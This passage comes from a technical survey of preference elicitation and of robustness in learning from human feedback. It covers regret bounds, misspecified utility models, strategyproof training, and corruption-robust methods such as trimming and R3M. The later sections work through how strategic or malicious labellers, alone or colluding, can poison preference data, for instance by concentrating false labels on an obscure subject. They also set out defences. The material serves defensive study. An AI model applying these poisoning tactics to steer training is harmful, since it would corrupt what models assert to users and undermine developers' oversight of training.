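| As possibly the one wrong answer | All | A | At most 2 |

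The method in the last row limits how many answers can be wrong instead of how wrong they can be. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) attributes a method of this kind to Bertsimas and O'Hair, but itself assumes error-free answers. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) allows a fixed share of the answers to be wrong. With one error allowed, the program can discard a weight only after two answers contradict it, so it needs to ask more questions. In this example, it finds the right flat only because the one answer it has is not enough to discard any weight.

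Escamocher and colleagues draw a large random sample of weight sets, count how many answers each set contradicts, and keep those within a chosen margin of the lowest count, so they don't have to fix the number of errors in advance. If the user errs with probability $\rho$ on each question, a wrong set that disagrees with the true one on $K$ of the questions asked will contradict $K(1-2\rho)$ more answers on average. With $\rho = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, that is 8 more contradictions, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the true weights will nearly always fit the answers better. With $K = 2$, the expected difference is only 1.6, and a single mistake can leave the two sets tied. The method is fast enough for real-time use and needs no starting probabilities, but it gives no hard bound on regret.

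Some real applications require many more than ten questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 per participant in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They asked people to compare the overall results of allocation policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, rather than choose which of two patients should get a heart. Their algorithm first narrows the weights quickly with a method that can certify its accuracy only afterwards. It then switches to a slower method with a limit, set in advance, on the expected number of questions. The formal guarantees mostly assume error-free answers.

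The extra questions make the result usable for options nobody has thought of yet. A regret guarantee applies only to the options the program considered. Once the tenant has chosen A over C, $w$ must lie between one third and 0.8, and A has a maximum regret of zero. If flat E then comes on the market, A could be worse than E by 2.67, and the program has to ask more questions. Zilberstein and colleagues learn the weights, which they can also apply to future policies. The current American policy for hearts achieves 66 per cent of the best result possible with hindsight, judged by the participants' combined utility function, and the researchers' optimised policy achieves 95 per cent. The comparison favours the optimised policy, because the researchers optimised it for the same function.

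### When the model has the wrong form

All these guarantees assume that utility has the right form and depends on the right attributes. Simple forms are hard to avoid because, as Zilberstein and colleagues prove, if utility can be any function that rises with every attribute, finding the best outcome for just two people can require information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. In their study, a weighted sum of the attributes predicted participants' choices at least as well as language models that also read the participants' explanations.

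A program can assume the wrong form for a tenant's preferences and still fit all her answers. Suppose the tenant judges a flat by its worse score alone. She prefers A (10, 4) to B (3, 7), because 4 is more than 3, and she prefers C (6, 6) to A. The program fits both answers with a $w$ between 0.3 and one third. For any such $w$, a new flat F, which scores (12, 3.5), has a weighted score of at least 6.05, so the program recommends it over C with a maximum regret of zero. But the tenant values F at 3.5 and C at 6.

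With more questions, possibilistic elicitation can sometimes detect that the program has assumed the wrong formula for a user's preferences. Adam and Destercke simulated users who put most of the weight on an option's lowest score, while the program assumed a fixed weight for each attribute. The inconsistency became clear within 15 questions, but took longer to appear for users whose rule was closer to a weighted sum. *Handling inconsistency caused by a inadequate preferential model choice* studies what happens if the program switches to another formula during the questioning.

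A person may also have no single set of weights to learn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) considers individuals torn between their own priorities. The rules learned from their answers had a worst-case regret of 17 to 39 per cent of the maximum utility range, depending on how the individuals resolved the conflict. Learners that accounted for indecision reached a low worst-case regret much faster, which is a reason to let people answer that they cannot decide.

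A missing attribute is harder to detect, and no regret bound covers it. Boutilier and colleagues address the case in which a user cares about a quality that the catalogue does not list but that can be defined by attributes it does list. For example, one driver may call a car "safe" if it has airbags and child restraints, and another if it has good brakes. Their program asks the user which cars she considers safe and how much safety matters to her, and it minimises the maximum regret over all the definitions and weights that remain possible. It can stop asking before her full definition is known if the remaining details would not affect the choice. For qualities that listed attributes cannot define, such as whether a car looks good, Boutilier and colleagues recommend learning from the choices of many other users.

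## Strategic and malicious feedback

When developers combine many people's answers in one preference model, a false answer can change the results for everyone, so some people will have a reason to give one. A tenant whose answers affect only her own flat recommendations has no such reason, because a false answer would just make those recommendations worse.

Careless labellers make mistakes that mostly resemble random label noise. Strategic labellers lie when doing so would make the system suit them better. For example, an employee of a software firm might mark down every answer that recommends a rival product. Malicious labellers want to do damage, such as making a chatbot assert a falsehood, even if the chatbot becomes less useful to them too. Developers can discourage strategic labellers by ensuring that lying doesn't benefit them, but this won't stop malicious labellers, so developers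 also have to limit the harm that malicious data can do.

How much of the feedback a person can control depends on their access. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who choose only the labels for a fixed set of comparisons, as paid annotators usually do. An ordinary chatbot user also writes the prompts, decides which answers to rate and can open several accounts. Someone who breaks into the database has the most control. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) assumes an attacker who reads every record before choosing which labels to change, up to a fixed share. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can also alter the options that people compared.

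### When lying pays

A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by lying, whatever the others report. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average true value of policy $\pi$ to labeller $i$, and $\hat\pi(D_i, D_{-i})$ for the policy trained on her comparisons $D_i$ and everyone else's $D_{-i}$. If $D_i^*$ is her honest data and $\tilde D_i$ any false data, a strategyproof method guarantees that

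$$J_i\big(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; J_i\big(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i})\big),$$

on average over the randomness in her answers. An approximately strategyproof method allows a small gain from lying.

Existing methods fail this test. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about courtesy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on courtesy. A method that maximises average value picks A, because its total value across the two labellers is 1, compared with 0.75 for B. Now suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike courtesy as much as she likes brevity. Her reported value for A falls to 0, which lowers A's total to 0.5. The method then picks B, and her true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

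Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the value to the worst-off labeller. They also cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard preference training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. Under this rule, voters can gain by ranking the strongest rival to their favourite last.

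A single dishonest labeller can do far more damage than this. The proof concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and colleagues that estimates each labeller's rewards separately and maximises a cautious estimate of their average. In a simplified version of the construction, ten honest labellers care about accuracy with a weight of 1 each, and an eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, and its faint mention of the brand is worth 0.01 to the eleventh labeller. B also scores 1 for rhyme, which none of the labellers value. The eleventh labeller falsely claims to value rhyme with a weight of 10, the highest the method accepts. B's reported total is then 10 and A's is 9.9, so the method picks B, and the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

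With more data, the method would only learn her false report more exactly. This lie succeeds because she can report a preference as strong as those of the ten others combined. If no labeller could report a weight above 1, B's total would be 1. The lie about courtesy would still work, since it needs no weight above 1.

### Why honesty has a price

No method can avoid the problem in general. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare (the average true value to the labellers).

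The proof treats training as an election among several possible answers to one prompt. It gives each answer its own feature, so that a labeller can assign any values to the answers. The proof then assumes that a labeller's favourite is worth 1 to her, her second choice almost 1, and the rest almost 0. A method that picks an answer from the labellers' reports is then a voting rule, and if the method is strategyproof, so is the rule.

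The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any deterministic strategyproof rule that can elect three or more answers is a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects the favourite of one fixed labeller. Suppose the dictator prefers A and ranks B second, while the nine other labellers love B and get almost nothing from A. The rule elects A, for an average value of about 0.1, when B would have given nearly 1. The theorem does not apply to a rule that can elect only two answers, but the average value under such a rule is close to zero when everyone loves a third answer and gets almost nothing from those two.

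Choosing at random does not help much. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed options. Suppose each of the ten labellers has a different favourite, and one compromise answer is worth almost 1 to all of them. A dictatorship never elects the compromise, and a two-option rule can elect it only if it is one of the two options. If any of 1,000 answers could be the compromise, the lottery must give at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.2 per cent. When that answer is the compromise, average welfare is again about 0.1.

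A lottery can always reach this limit if no answer has a negative value. The developers pick a labeller at random and give her the answer she likes best. Nobody gains by lying, and each labeller has a $1/k$ chance of getting her best outcome. Doing better requires some restriction on what labellers can want or on what policies can do.

### The pessimistic median

Labellers can gain by exaggerating when their reports are averaged, but not when the median is used. Suppose five labellers state the ideal length of an answer in hundreds of words, and report 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 10. The mean is 2.4, or 240 words, and the median is 0.5, or 50 words. If the fifth labeller actually wants 240 words, her exaggeration gets her exactly that under the mean, whereas an honest report of 2.4 would bring the mean to only 0.88, or 88 words. Under the median, no report of hers can change the result.

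Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeller's comparisons.
2. Surround each fitted set with a confidence region that very probably contains the weights behind her answers.
3. Take one candidate from every labeller's region and find the median weight for each feature. All such combinations together give a set of possible medians.
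4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step is pessimism, in the sense used earlier. The guarantee of honesty also requires that the average features policies can achieve form a box, meaning that a policy can set each feature anywhere between its lowest and highest level without affecting the others. The best policy then sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum.

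In that case, only the signs of the median weights matter, so training becomes a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. A labeller who wants more of a feature already counts as a vote for more, however strongly she states her preference. The impossibility proof does not apply because it relies on competing answers, each with its own feature, where making one answer more likely makes the others less likely.

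Real answers seldom meet this condition. Longer answers, for example, are usually also more complete. When the condition fails, a labeller can gain by misreporting her weights. Suppose three labellers put weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 on brevity and 0.4, 1 and 0 on courtesy, so the medians are 0.6 and 0.4. Of the two answers from before, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.45, so the method picks A. The first labeller prefers B, which she values at 0.75, to A, which she values at 0.7. If she claims not to care about courtesy, its median weight falls to 0. A's score then falls to 0.3, below B's 0.45, and the method picks B.

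Even with the assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof when data are limited. A labeller who slightly likes a feature may by chance give answers that suggest she dislikes it, so she can gain a little by overstating how much she likes it. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of her comparisons. Her comparisons must also cover every policy that a lie might produce, whereas pessimistic methods usually need good coverage of only the best policy.

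If the labellers are honest, the loss of welfare compared with the best policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\,k\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\kappa$ is larger when some labeller's comparisons cover the best policy poorly. The left-hand term is the cost of using a median when welfare depends on the mean. The right-hand term comes from estimating each labeller's weights, and it grows with the number of labellers. Ignoring logarithms, ten times as many labellers would each have to supply 100 times as many comparisons to keep it level. The work contains no experiments, so nobody knows how large these errors are in practice.

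### What a median leaves out

The left-hand term of the bound is too optimistic. According to the proof, the labellers' median weight approaches their mean as more of them take part, but this is true only if the median and mean of the whole population are equal, as they are in a symmetric distribution. Suppose 60 per cent of people find allergy warnings in recipes a slight nuisance, with a weight of −0.1, while 40 per cent rely on them, with a weight of 1. The mean weight is 0.34, so including the warnings is best, but the method leaves them out because the median is −0.1. The loss is 0.34 per person however many labellers there are.

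The minority in this example has a real grievance, and the median does not reflect how much they stand to lose. The same may be true of the labeller who reported an ideal length of 1,000 words. Even if she sincerely needs a full explanation, a report of 10 affects the median no more than a report of 0.6 would. Developers could look for such cases by comparing the mean with the median for each feature and, where the two differ widely, asking the people whose reports cause the difference for their reasons.

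Strategyproofness also guarantees only that no labeller can gain by lying alone, so labellers who lie together can still gain. Suppose three labellers decide by separate majority votes whether to allow jokes and emojis. The first gains 1.5 from jokes and loses 1 from emojis, the second gains 1.5 from emojis and loses 1 from jokes, and the third loses 1 from each. If everyone votes honestly, both are rejected. If the first two agree to vote for both, each gains 0.5 and the third loses 2.

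### When an attacker changes part of the data

A malicious labeller does not need to gain anything, so guarantees against him must hold for any false data. Mandal and colleagues assume that an attacker has altered at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the records, and that the developers know $\varepsilon$. To trim the data, their method fits scores to the records, keeps the share $1-\varepsilon$ that those scores explain best, fits new scores to these, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. It also filters the options' features, because the attacker may have altered the options too. It then uses the fitted scores to train a policy, with pessimism where the data are incomplete.

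The guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the combinations of features. If they cover every combination, the loss of true value grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share, $\varepsilon$. With two weaker kinds of coverage, it grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, these three quantities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. The actual bounds multiply them by factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task, so these values show how the loss grows but do not predict its size.

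All these results assume that rewards and transitions between states are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues have run preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave tests on language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several interacting agents with their own preferences. Its bounds grow with $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and with the number of agents, but two of its three algorithms would take too much computation to run.

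### Treating bad labels as outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M that does not require the corrupted share in advance. It gives every record $i$ an outlier term $\eta_i$, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes

$$\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l) + \eta_i\big).$$

The method fits the scores and the outlier terms together, and adds a penalty of $\lambda|\eta_i|$ to each record's loss. A large $\eta_i$ explains away a label that contradicts the scores, and the penalty keeps such explanations rare. For given scores, the best value is

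$$\eta_i = \max\Big\{0,\ \ln\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\Big) - \big(r(x_i,y_i^w)-r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)\Big\}.$$

In ordinary fitting, each record's influence on the score gap is between 0 and 1, and is strongest when the label contradicts the current scores. With this formula, R3M caps that influence at $\lambda$, adding almost no computation to training.

Neither trimming nor R3M can detect lies directly. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people prefer answer A to answer B, so the true gap is 1.39. The table gives the fitted gap under three methods, with trimming removing 10 per cent of the records and $\lambda$ set to 0.4.

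| Recorded labels | Ordinary fit | Trimming | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 800 for A, 200 for B | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| 100 labels changed to B | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 100 labels changed to A | 2.20 | No limit | 3.07 |

Both methods help when the attacker supports the minority. In the other two cases, they make the estimate worse because they treat honest dissent as corruption. Real datasets rarely repeat the same comparison 1,000 times. In those datasets, a false label may be easier to detect because it conflicts with a pattern learned from many similar comparisons.

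The theory behind R3M bounds the squared error of the fitted score gaps, averaged over the recorded comparisons. With $s$ bad labels among $n$, and $m$ combinations of situation and answer, this error is very probably at most

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0\,m}{n}\right),$$

where $C_0$ is a constant and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the possible rewards and outlier terms get larger. The error disappears with more data only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. If they remain a fixed share, the bound stops falling.

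This bound does not show that R3M is better than ordinary fitting. The theorem's penalty corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the formulas above. No record's pull exceeds 1, so the cap never takes effect, every outlier term is zero, and the method reduces to ordinary fitting. Zhou and colleagues independently prove that ordinary fitting has an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when an attacker changes a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, or of order $\varepsilon$ with full coverage. A squared error of order $s/n$ means an error of order $\sqrt{s/n}$, which has the same form as $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the guarantees for fixed and vanishing shares are closer than they first appear.

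Zhou and colleagues also found that the 2024 proof by Mandal's team for full coverage mistakenly left out a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. The July 2026 version includes such a factor, which can make the bounds too loose to be useful when rewards are large.

The case for R3M therefore rests on its experiments. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels computed from the true reward and then corrupted. In the harshest test, they flipped the labels of the pairs that differed most in true reward. With about 6 per cent of labels flipped, R3M reached 90, 92 and 29 per cent of the return possible with the true reward, compared with 94, 88 and 19 per cent for ordinary fitting. With 25 per cent flipped, R3M reached 21, 26 and 16 per cent, compared with 9, 21 and 8 per cent for ordinary fitting, so it reduced the damage but all three robots still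 performed poorly. The results also varied a good deal between runs.

The researchers combined R3M with direct preference optimisation and trained Llama-2 7B on human preferences for dialogue and summaries, without adding any corruption. Claude 3 rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's in 64.1 per cent of dialogues and 62.1 per cent of summaries, compared with 59.9 and 57.7 per cent for the standard method. Each test set had 800 prompts, so chance could account for much of a four-point difference. R3M also did better when the researchers flipped labels at random, but they did not test it against people who coordinated their lies.

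### Privacy and corruption together

Preferences can reveal sensitive things about a person, so some developers may want to hide individual labels. In randomised response, a technique from survey research, software flips each label with a known probability $q$ before storing it. A single stored label is then weak evidence of the person's view, but a correction much like the one for random label noise recovers the overall pattern. The flips weaken this pattern, and the correction scales it back up by a factor of $c = 1/(1-2q)$.

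Zhou and colleagues show that the part of the error due to corruption is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the attacker acts before the flips and $c\sqrt\varepsilon$ if he acts after them. Suppose he changes 1 per cent of all labels from B to A, and the flip rate is 40 per cent, so that $c$ is 5. If he acts first, the flips shrink his effect on A's recorded share from 1 percentage point to 0.2, and the correction restores it to 1. If he acts after the software has applied the flips, the recorded share moves by the full point, and the correction increases this to 5 points.

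Privacy protection can therefore make a database more attractive to tamper with, so developers who use this protection have to guard the stored labels more carefully. The formal results again assume linear rewards. Zhou and colleagues report that the order had the same effect in a test on GPT2-large, a small, old language model, with 1,697 synthetic pairs of answers to financial questions.

### Does honest feedback dilute bad feedback?

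More honest labels help if the number of bad labels stays the same. A hundred bad labels are 10 per cent of a dataset of 1,000 but 0.1 per cent of a dataset of 100,000. If attackers open accounts as fast as honest users do, the share of bad labels, $\varepsilon$, stays constant. No method can then remove the error entirely, because Zhou and colleagues point to a known lower bound on the error of learning from recorded data, which grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

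Bad labels can be a tiny share of a dataset and still be the majority on one subject. If 100 bad labels all concern an obscure subject with only 50 honest labels, two thirds of the labels on that subject are bad. The guarantee for R3M hardly restricts such damage, because it averages the squared error over all comparisons. An error of 5 in the score gap on 100 of 100,000 comparisons adds only 0.025 to that average. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that one ordinary user's feedback could change what small test models assert as fact.

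Developers should therefore check how many independent people support what the model has learned about a particular subject. A large total number of labels can be falsely reassuring, because only a few people may have supplied the labels on that subject.

### Defences

Limits on each user's influence have the strongest mathematical support. The median is one such limit, since an attacker has to control about half the labellers to move it outside the range of the honest reports. A cap on the number of labels per account is simpler. If one user supplies 500 of 10,000 labels, a cap of ten reduces that user's share from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. With 50 accounts, the same user can supply 500 labels again, so the cap works only if accounts are hard to obtain. These arguments do not show how well such limits work in a product with millions of users, many of whom rate only one or two answers.

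Other proposals pay labellers in ways that make truthful feedback worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these payments often impractical. They also describe a method by Hao and Duan that learns over time which labellers are most accurate and gives them more weight. Both approaches target strategic labellers, and a patient attacker could build up a good record before starting to lie.

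Anomaly checks have some experimental support. In the robot tests, corrupted labels were much more common among records to which R3M gave a positive outlier term than among the rest. In the human data, R3M flagged 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summary labels, and Claude 3 disagreed with flagged labels more often than with unflagged ones. It is better to review flagged records than to delete them automatically, because honest annotators with minority views also produce unusual labels. A group of attackers who all give the same false labels may produce no outliers.

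Provenance is a record of who gave each label, when, and about which version of the model. Developers need it to enforce a cap, to spot a cluster of accounts that always agree, or to retrain without the labels from a suspect source, but it does not stop an attack. None of the experiments above measures its benefit. Keeping this record also conflicts with privacy, although developers can store a pseudonym for each account instead of a name.

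Tests before release are the last chance to catch a change that the other defences missed. They should not rely on the kind of feedback used in training. The A/B test for the GPT-4o update had this weakness. Broad tests can also miss a narrow change, as they did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If feedback has altered the answer to one question in 1,000, a random sample needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected question.

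A targeted test takes less work. Developers can list the subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the recent feedback, ask the old and new versions of the model about them, and check every claim that changed against an independent source.
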